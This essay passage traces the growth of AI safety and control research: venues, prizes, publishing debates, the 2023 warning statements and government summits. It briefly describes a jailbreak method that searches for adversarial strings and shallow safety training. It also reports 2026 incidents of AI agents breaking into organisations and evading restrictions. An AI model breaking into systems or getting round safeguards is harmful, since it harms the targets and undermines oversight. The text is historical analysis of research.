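Part of the difficulty may lie in what machine-learning reviewers expect of a good paper. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes a mismatch between these expectations and the aims of alignment research. Most machine-learning researchers try to show that a system can do something, and they report its average performance. An alignment researcher often needs to show that a system will not do something, even in rare cases or when it is trying to hide its intentions. A success rate of 99.9 per cent would impress most reviewers, but the remaining 0.1 per cent might be the only part that matters for safety. A reviewer who applies the usual standards may therefore mark down a careful alignment paper even if they have nothing against the subject.

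In the same work, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University checked ten alignment papers and found that nine openly discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or any other independent check of its central claim. The sample was very small, Navaie coded it alone, and he did not compare it with ordinary machine-learning papers. The result gives reviewers a reason to ask for more checking, but it does not show that alignment research is less reliable than neighbouring fields.

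### Tracks, categories and prizes

Conference organisers also decide which subjects to name. AAAI added a special track on safe and robust AI for its February 2023 conference. Authors had submitted their papers the previous summer, before ChatGPT came out. Two years later AAAI opened a track specifically on AI alignment. ICLR had a subject category covering safety, fairness and privacy for its 2024 conference, and the organisers put "alignment" at the front of that category's name for 2025.

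A special track helps control research because its organisers recruit reviewers who know the subject and are less likely to consider the whole question silly. For the same reason, acceptance there is weaker evidence of the wider field's approval than acceptance by general reviewers. The 2023 track shows that AAAI's organisers were willing to give safety its own place before the public warnings, although they described it in terms of robustness rather than alignment.

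ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, a year after it rejected Ngo's position paper. The track covers every subject in machine learning, but it helps control research because some of the field's main questions concern systems that nobody has built yet, and the track's reviewers expect an argument and do not require a new method.

Prizes are rarer than publication and show what a small group of senior people admire. In 2024 ICML gave one of its best paper awards to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues. They tested debate, a form of scalable oversight that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two language models that have read a text argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who has not read the text decides between them. Human judges and weaker models both chose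 the right answer more often after a debate than without one.

This award is about as clear a sign of respect as a conference can give, and it went to work near the centre of control research. The following year ICLR honoured a paper showing that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer, which makes the training easy to get around. Both papers report experiments on existing models, so a prize committee can admire them without sharing the fear that AI will cause extinction.

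Work in neighbouring subjects had won such prizes long before. ICML gave a best paper award in 2017 for a method of tracing a model's predictions back to its training data, and another in 2018 for breaking a set of supposed defences against attack. Many people would now count both as AI safety research. The 2024 award is more unusual because the winning method was designed for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

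### Whether to seek academic publication at all

Some people who work on control research have never submitted it to a conference. They publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where readers comment on one another's posts. Counts of conference papers therefore leave out their work, and other scientists may not learn of it, because searches of academic databases usually don't find forum posts.

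In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) urged his colleagues to make their work legible to existing academic communities, and suggested that funders might make grants depend on it. He added, cynically, that researchers who don't publish protect their own position, because people who want to enter the area must come and ask them, and nobody more skilled finds their mistakes.

Many readers disagreed. One, who had recently left neuroscience, considered the forum better than a journal because experts criticise a post publicly within days, while journal review takes months and happens in private. Another thought that preparing results for a machine-learning conference could halve some people's research output, or do more harm if it influenced which problems they chose. He worried that academia rewards visible signs of progress over progress itself. People with university jobs, such as Krueger,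 would keep explaining the ideas to other academics anyway.

Some people also disputed the idea of the moat, because forum posts are free, often easier to read than papers, and open to any outsider who follows a link. A more ordinary explanation is that formatting a paper and answering reviewers are tedious, and people who dislike this work persuade themselves it has little value.

Krueger's supporters replied that authors were wrong to consider only the time publishing took them. Most of the benefit goes to other people, who can find the result, check it and build on it, so researchers who ignore that benefit will publish too little. One supporter, who wrote for both audiences, said that peer review forced him to think more clearly. He suspected that academic reviewers would quickly dismiss some of the forum's apparent discoveries as incomplete or as repeats of work its authors had never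 heard of. Publication also matters more to people at the start of a career, who may have nothing else to show an employer.

The disagreement depends partly on who can improve the research. A conference adds little but delay if most of the people able to judge a result already read the forum. But if statisticians, economists or control engineers could find errors or supply missing tools, researchers who rely on the forum for convenience lose more than they notice. The second possibility looks more likely to an outsider, since a community can't easily tell how much it is missing. The claim that publication would halve a researcher's output is also plausible for highly theoretical work, though, and neither side had measurements.

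As a compromise, some participants preferred that authors post their work as preprints, which are easier to find and cite and avoid months of review. However, the moderators of the main preprint server had turned away some forum posts that did not look like research articles. A preprint also gives the author no reviews and no evidence that anyone outside the community approves of the work.

Critics of academic publishing had a weaker case on legitimacy than on research speed, because university hiring and the choice of reviewers both depend on conference papers. About two years after Krueger's post, a participant looking back on it wrote that there had been "significant movement" towards publication. If he was right, some of the rise in accepted papers came from authors who began submitting work they would once have posted on a forum.

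### A journal for theoretical work

In 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment because, they said, existing venues underserve foundational research, meaning the concepts and theory that other work relies on. A careful paper of this sort may be too hard to assess as a blog post, yet have little chance at a conference whose reviewers look for better scores on a standard test. Often the conference has no suitable reviewers. Silva's figures fit this complaint, because agent foundations hardly grew while nearly everything else did, but they would look the same if few people had submitted such papers.

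*An alignment journal* describes plans to pay reviewers and have them write an abstract for each accepted paper, explaining who the paper is for, what it contributes and what readers should be careful about. The founders hope to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, which would answer one of the main objections to academic publishing.

The Alignment Journal has since begun inviting submissions from selected authors, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. Its advisers include Christiano, Irving and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a 2026 Fields Medal and works on safety at OpenAI. A decade earlier, it would have been hard to imagine such people supporting a journal whose stated aim is to help design a superintelligent AI that shares human values.

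The editors expect a paper to make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The claim might be a theorem, an impossibility proof, or an argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors will normally reject interpretability papers that only report findings about a model, and papers on attack and defence that do not engage with theory. These two kinds of research contributed the most papers to the safety class at the conferences, so the editors are trying to publish work that the recent growth has mostly left out.

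The journal's organisers are also careful about how it will look to outsiders. When a reader asked whether it would accept speculative philosophy, one of them replied that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal in a field whose boundaries are disputed.

The journal's first-year funding comes mainly from a fund for AI safety projects, with some from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. The editors judge a paper partly by whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read. That is a sensible rule for a specialist journal, but it means that publication there will mainly show that people who already take the subject seriously approve of the work. Its value to a young theorist will depend on whether mathematics and computer science departments without that commitment count the paper when hiring.

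## Whether the statements caused the change

AI safety papers, jobs and grants all multiplied after the spring of 2023. The pause letter, the extinction statement and GPT-4 all came out that spring, and companies, donors and governments were also starting to spend more. The growth alone does not show which of these contributed to it.

The new models were also part of the reason for the statements. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after using ChatGPT, and far fewer people would have signed either document without it. Judging the statements' own effect therefore requires estimating how much control research would have grown if the same models had appeared and nobody had signed anything.

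### What the other explanations predict

ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have caused the change by making the risks easier to imagine. A researcher who had thought of a persuasive machine as science fiction could now argue with one. That should have raised interest in every kind of harm, because a chatbot that confidently states falsehoods brings misinformation to mind at least as readily as loss of control.

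Language models also became available for experiments. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues looked for odd strings of characters that make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. They needed the model's weights to calculate how each change to a string affected the probability of the forbidden answer. Some developers had begun to share their weights, so the team found strings using those models, then showed that many also worked on ChatGPT. A few years earlier, hardly any university group had a capable chatbot to attack. If such experiments drove the growth, it should be greatest in subjects that researchers can study by experimenting on language models, and small in pure theory.

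Money from companies and philanthropists takes longer to have an effect. A funder has to choose projects, the recipients have to hire someone, and that person may need a year or more to finish a paper. Growth should therefore lag the spending and favour the subjects funders asked for. The effects of government money should appear later still, because governments started later.

If the statements themselves caused the growth, it should begin with papers submitted in the second half of 2023 and be strongest in work on losing control of advanced AI. It should also appear in theoretical work, which needs neither a chatbot nor a large budget.

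### Papers written before the warnings

Authors submit papers months before a conference. The table lists the six main machine-learning and language conferences of 2023 in order of submission deadline, with the number of accepted papers that Silva collected from each.

| Conference in 2023 | Deadline for papers | Accepted papers | Already public by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 15 August 2022 | 1,720 | None of the events below |
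| ICLR | 28 September 2022 | 1,573 | None of the events below |
| ACL | 20 January 2023 | 1,072 | ChatGPT |
| ICML | 26 January 2023 | 1,828 | ChatGPT |
| NeurIPS | 17 May 2023 | 3,218 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, pause letter |
| EMNLP | 23 June 2023 | 1,046 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, both documents |

Authors had submitted about 59 per cent of these papers before the pause letter and 90 per cent before the extinction statement. Most of the remaining papers probably describe work already under way, since few people can plan, run and write up a study in seven weeks. Yet the safety share had doubled, from 0.7 per cent in 2021–22 to 1.5 per cent in 2023, so the growth began before the statements could have caused it.

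All the 2024 papers at these conferences were submitted after both documents were published, starting with AAAI's deadline in August 2023. The safety share had been growing by roughly 60 per cent a year, but it grew by 168 per cent between 2023 and 2024, and by 59 per cent the year after. At the earlier rate, the 2024 share would have been about 2.4 per cent instead of 4.0, a difference of some 240 papers. These figures are rough, because the earlier rate is based on fewer than 300 safety papers over three years, but something around 2023 seems to have sped up the growth.

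Government money came too late to explain the increase in safety papers in 2024. Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, after the deadlines for a third of the 2024 papers, and had barely begun to support outside research by the last deadline, in June 2024. OpenAI announced its academic grants in December 2023, so they could have paid for few of these papers. Earlier hiring by companies is harder to rule out as a cause, but the number of full-time technical safety staff grew by about 26 per cent a year, while safety papers more than tripled in one year, so people outside the specialist organisations probably wrote many of the additional papers.

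The effects of the statements cannot be separated from those of the new models by comparing conference deadlines. GPT-4 and both statements appeared between the January deadlines and the one in August, as did Llama 2, a language model that almost anyone could download after Meta published its weights in July. Only NeurIPS and EMNLP had deadlines in between, and both came too soon after the statements for researchers to do much new work.

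### Ethics papers as a comparison

Comparing safety research with ethics research helps check whether all research on AI's effects on people was growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the safety share rose by 2.5 percentage points, while the ethics share stayed nearly flat.

The comparison also counts against the idea that chatbots made all harms more vivid. If they had, some of the extra worry should have gone into papers on misinformation, discrimination and privacy. But the mix of subjects within ethics barely changed, with fairness near 40 per cent and privacy near 22 per cent. Ethics researchers may still have worried more without publishing a larger share of the papers.

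Crediting the statements with the whole difference between safety and ethics would be reasonable only if the two subjects would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They were already growing at different rates before the statements, as the safety share had doubled by 2023 while the ethics share had hardly moved.

The new models also helped safety research more than ethics research. Researchers studying whether hospitals or employers treated people fairly already had real systems to examine, and GPT-4 did not make it much easier to get those institutions' records. But anyone who wanted to study how a capable model misbehaves could suddenly do so from their own computer. Language models alone could therefore have caused a steep rise in safety papers while the number of ethics papers stayed flat.

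Researchers could also move between ethics and safety. If a student who would have written about biased chatbots in 2022 wrote about attacks on chatbots in 2024, safety gained a paper and ethics lost one. The difference between the two shares would then overstate the growth in research as a whole. Silva's rules add to the problem, because they normally count a study of social bias in language models as ethics and a study of attacks on the same models as safety.

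### The subjects that grew

The signatories warned about machines escaping human control, so if their warnings had a strong effect, it should be visible in what people chose to study. These approximate numbers come from applying Silva's yearly percentages to the totals.

| Group of safety papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models, mainly interpretability | 19 | 417 |
| Attacking, defending, training or testing models | 6 | 770 |
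| Mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals | 6 | 8 |

The theoretical group is the most informative because it deals directly with questions such as why a capable system might resist correction, and researchers can do this work without access to a model. If the statements had persuaded many people that loss of control was an urgent scientific problem, some of them should have turned to theory, but the group hardly grew. Theorists are scarce and conferences may not welcome their papers, so the small number does not prove that nobody was persuaded. Still, it fits much better with the explanation that the change came from models becoming available.

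The methods used in safety papers support the same conclusion. About 94 per cent of the papers rely on automated measurements, 38 per cent analyse the inside of a model, and 21 per cent involve an attack. Only about 1 per cent study people. A researcher with a downloaded model and some computing power can do most of this work. Silva links the growth of attacks, safeguards and alignment training to the arrival of chat models.

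The statements may still have caused some of the growth. The pause letter called for systems that were more interpretable and better aligned, and interpretability and alignment training together make up 53 per cent of all the safety papers. Growth in these subjects could therefore have come from the letter, from the availability of models, or from both. There are almost no papers on scheming, perhaps because researchers did not care about it, or perhaps because they lacked models capable enough to scheme in a way that anyone could study.

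The documents may also have changed how authors described their work. A researcher who tested a model's reliability in 2022 might have avoided the word "safety", then used it in 2024 because Hinton had made it respectable. This could have raised Silva's count without any change in the research. The new label would still be evidence of legitimacy, since authors don't usually adopt a label they expect reviewers to dislike.

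Silva attributes the rise of AI safety to political and financial influence, and argues that large developers' safety policies help determine which research gets funded and published. Those policies focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If they had determined what people published, tests of dangerous abilities should have multiplied. But such tests remained rare at the conferences, though companies publish others in their own reports. The policies also don't explain why so many people began to study interpretability.

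A better test would use the lists of signatories. GPT-4 reached every computer science department at about the same time, but only some departments had a member who signed the extinction statement. The test would compare departments that had published similar numbers of control papers before 2023. If output then rose faster in those with a signatory, even among people who had never worked with the signatory, this would suggest that a colleague's signature made a difference. The result would not be conclusive, because departments with signatories may already have been more receptive to the subject. But it would come closer to testing the threshold model, in which people speak out once enough of those around them have done so.

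### The route through government

The documents could also have helped research on AI control indirectly, by persuading politicians to fund it. Britain is the best place to look for this effect because its government acted early and explained its reasons in public.

Britain's £100 million taskforce, announced on 24 April 2023, began with a mostly industrial aim. The law firm Akin Gump, in *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), described a plan to develop "safe and reliable" models that could rival ChatGPT and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* made the taskforce responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability". In June, when ministers appointed Ian Hogarth to run it, they described its work as "vital AI safety research" in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

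The extinction statement came out between those two announcements, but a meeting that may have mattered more also took place in that period. On 24 May, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. Their joint statement, which the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* reproduces, listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The three executives therefore talked to him about the subject in person six days before they signed the extinction statement.

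Britain announced an international summit on AI safety within nine days of the extinction statement, as Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported on 8 June. Officials mentioned a warning from dozens of leading experts "last week", according to Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Governments seldom arrange a summit in nine days, so officials had probably begun planning earlier, but the statement was at least prominent enough for them to use it as a reason.

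Two leaders later quoted the sentence in full. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, did so in September in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, then called for a scientific panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change. The European Union's AI law had already spent two years in the legislative process, so the warning cannot have started it, but the panel was a newer idea.

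In October, Sunak (2023) went further in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and gave the warnings as a reason for government action. He said that when so many of the technology's biggest developers warn of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act", and then announced the AI Safety Institute. He also told his audience not to lose sleep over extinction and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen.

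This testimony is unusually direct, because Sunak named the document and connected it to a decision within five months of its publication. But politicians often quote eminent people to support what they already want to do. Sunak had provided the £100 million in April, and on the day of the speech his government published its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. He also appealed to the authority of developers, which suggests that the company heads' signatures impressed him more than the professors'.

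Others described Sunak's motives differently. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) quotes Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the AI law through the European Parliament. He said that Sunak began to sound the alarm in earnest only after the March letter, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was promoting a rival approach and had reason to belittle the British one, though crediting the letter did not help his case. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak had chosen existential risk partly to avoid repeating the work of the Group of Seven. Critics suspected Sunak of courting technology companies and trying to improve his standing before an election.

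This evidence makes it likely that the documents affected how Sunak justified the safety institute, and plausible that they helped turn the summit towards extreme risks. It does not show that Britain would have spent less without them. Neither Hogarth's first report nor OpenAI's Superalignment announcement mentioned either document.

Unlike politicians, who explain their decisions in speeches, hiring committees and grant panels meet in private and seldom give reasons, so their silence is weak evidence that the warnings did not influence them. Among researchers, Krueger has given the clearest testimony that the extinction statement helped, but Krueger was involved in the statement, and the same testimony from people who were not would be stronger evidence.

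### From Bletchley to Singapore

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the 29 countries represented and the European Union agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. The writers were to summarise existing research and identify where more was needed, without recommending policies.

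In its press release, the UK government cited Bengio's Turing Award, his standing as the most-cited computer scientist and his work as an adviser. His warnings very likely played some part in the choice too, since he already sat on the taskforce's advisory board and had spent the year writing about these risks. Whatever the reasons, the appointment put a signatory of both documents in charge of the main international review of the evidence.

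Bengio's report became the International AI Safety Report. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give loss of control its own section, as one of eight risks. The senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Narayanan and Nelson, who had criticised the attention given to extinction, and Kasirzadeh is one of the writers. The report therefore carries more weight than another list of people who agreed with Bengio. An author explaining why a control paper matters can now cite a review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In 2015, the best available reference might have been a blog post or Bostrom's book.

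The second edition is also narrower than the first. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, because the writers chose to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems and wanted to avoid duplicating other assessments, including a new one by the United Nations. People who feared that talk of extinction would push present harms aside could reasonably see this as an example, though those harms are now covered in another report and are still discussed internationally.

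In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. They included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, officials from several governments' safety institutes, and academics from China and the United States. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) builds on Bengio's report and divides technical AI safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and control.

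They defined control as "monitoring a system after it has been created and intervening where needed". This definition excludes alignment, which they placed under development, while interpretability research can fall under any of the three areas. The control category also includes work that has little to do with keeping a system correctable, such as preparing the economy for changes caused by AI. Still, governments and rival companies had put control on a shared list under its own name, ten years after the Future of Life Institute wrote a cautious letter that did not use the term.

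The list has already affected how other people define the field. Silva drew up categories for safety papers using two research agendas, one of which was the Singapore document.

The agreement is less independent of the 2023 warnings than it looks. Of the eight members of the planning committee, Bengio and Russell had signed both documents, and Tegmark runs the institute that published the pause letter. The committee invited people who were willing to spend a day on AI safety, so a researcher who thought the subject misguided had little reason to attend. The committee also revised the draft until it contained points of broad agreement. The participants did not commit any money or promise to hire anyone.

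Each step from the extinction statement to Singapore is plausible, but the causal link weakens with each one. Sunak might have held a summit on AI anyway, and a different summit might still have produced a scientific report. This sequence also cannot explain the jump in papers in 2024, since most of its results came later. It probably contributed more to the jobs at the British institute and the alignment grants of 2026, which have only begun to affect publication.

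### The letter and incidents of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter. The 2023 statements got most of their influence from a few famous names, whereas many of the 2026 signatories worked in the same offices. If researchers pay more attention to their immediate colleagues than to famous people they don't work with, a letter like this should do more than the 2023 statements to change what people are willing to say at work.

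That summer, AI systems also did things that the 2023 signatories could describe only in theory. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. These incidents make it harder to claim, as a sceptic could have in 2023, that nothing in existing systems resembles loss of control.

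None of this can explain the rise in safety papers between 2020 and 2025, because the last papers in the count had been submitted by the summer of 2025. On the usual conference calendar, even most of the papers published in 2026 were finished before July. That makes 2026 a useful baseline, as the last year of papers that the letter and the incidents could hardly have influenced.

From 2027, the causes will be hard to separate. As in the spring of 2023, a public letter appeared at almost the same time as a dramatic change in what people knew about AI. The incidents also give researchers records of agents that evaded their restrictions, which makes monitoring and control easier to study. More work on those subjects would earlier have suggested that researchers were listening to the warnings, but after 2026 it could equally mean that they had new data. Students who chose the subject because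 of Hinton or Bengio in 2023 will also be finishing their doctorates around 2028, so late effects of the first warnings will overlap with early effects of the second.

Opinion was already moving before the summer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report the results of a second meeting, held in May, with contributors from 13 countries. They kept control as one of their main areas and moved society's ability to cope with failures into a separate area. They cited recent experience, writing that AI systems that undermine control had become "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and that developers increasingly used AI to supervise other AI. Any estimate of the July letter's effect will have to allow for the evidence that researchers could already cite two months earlier.
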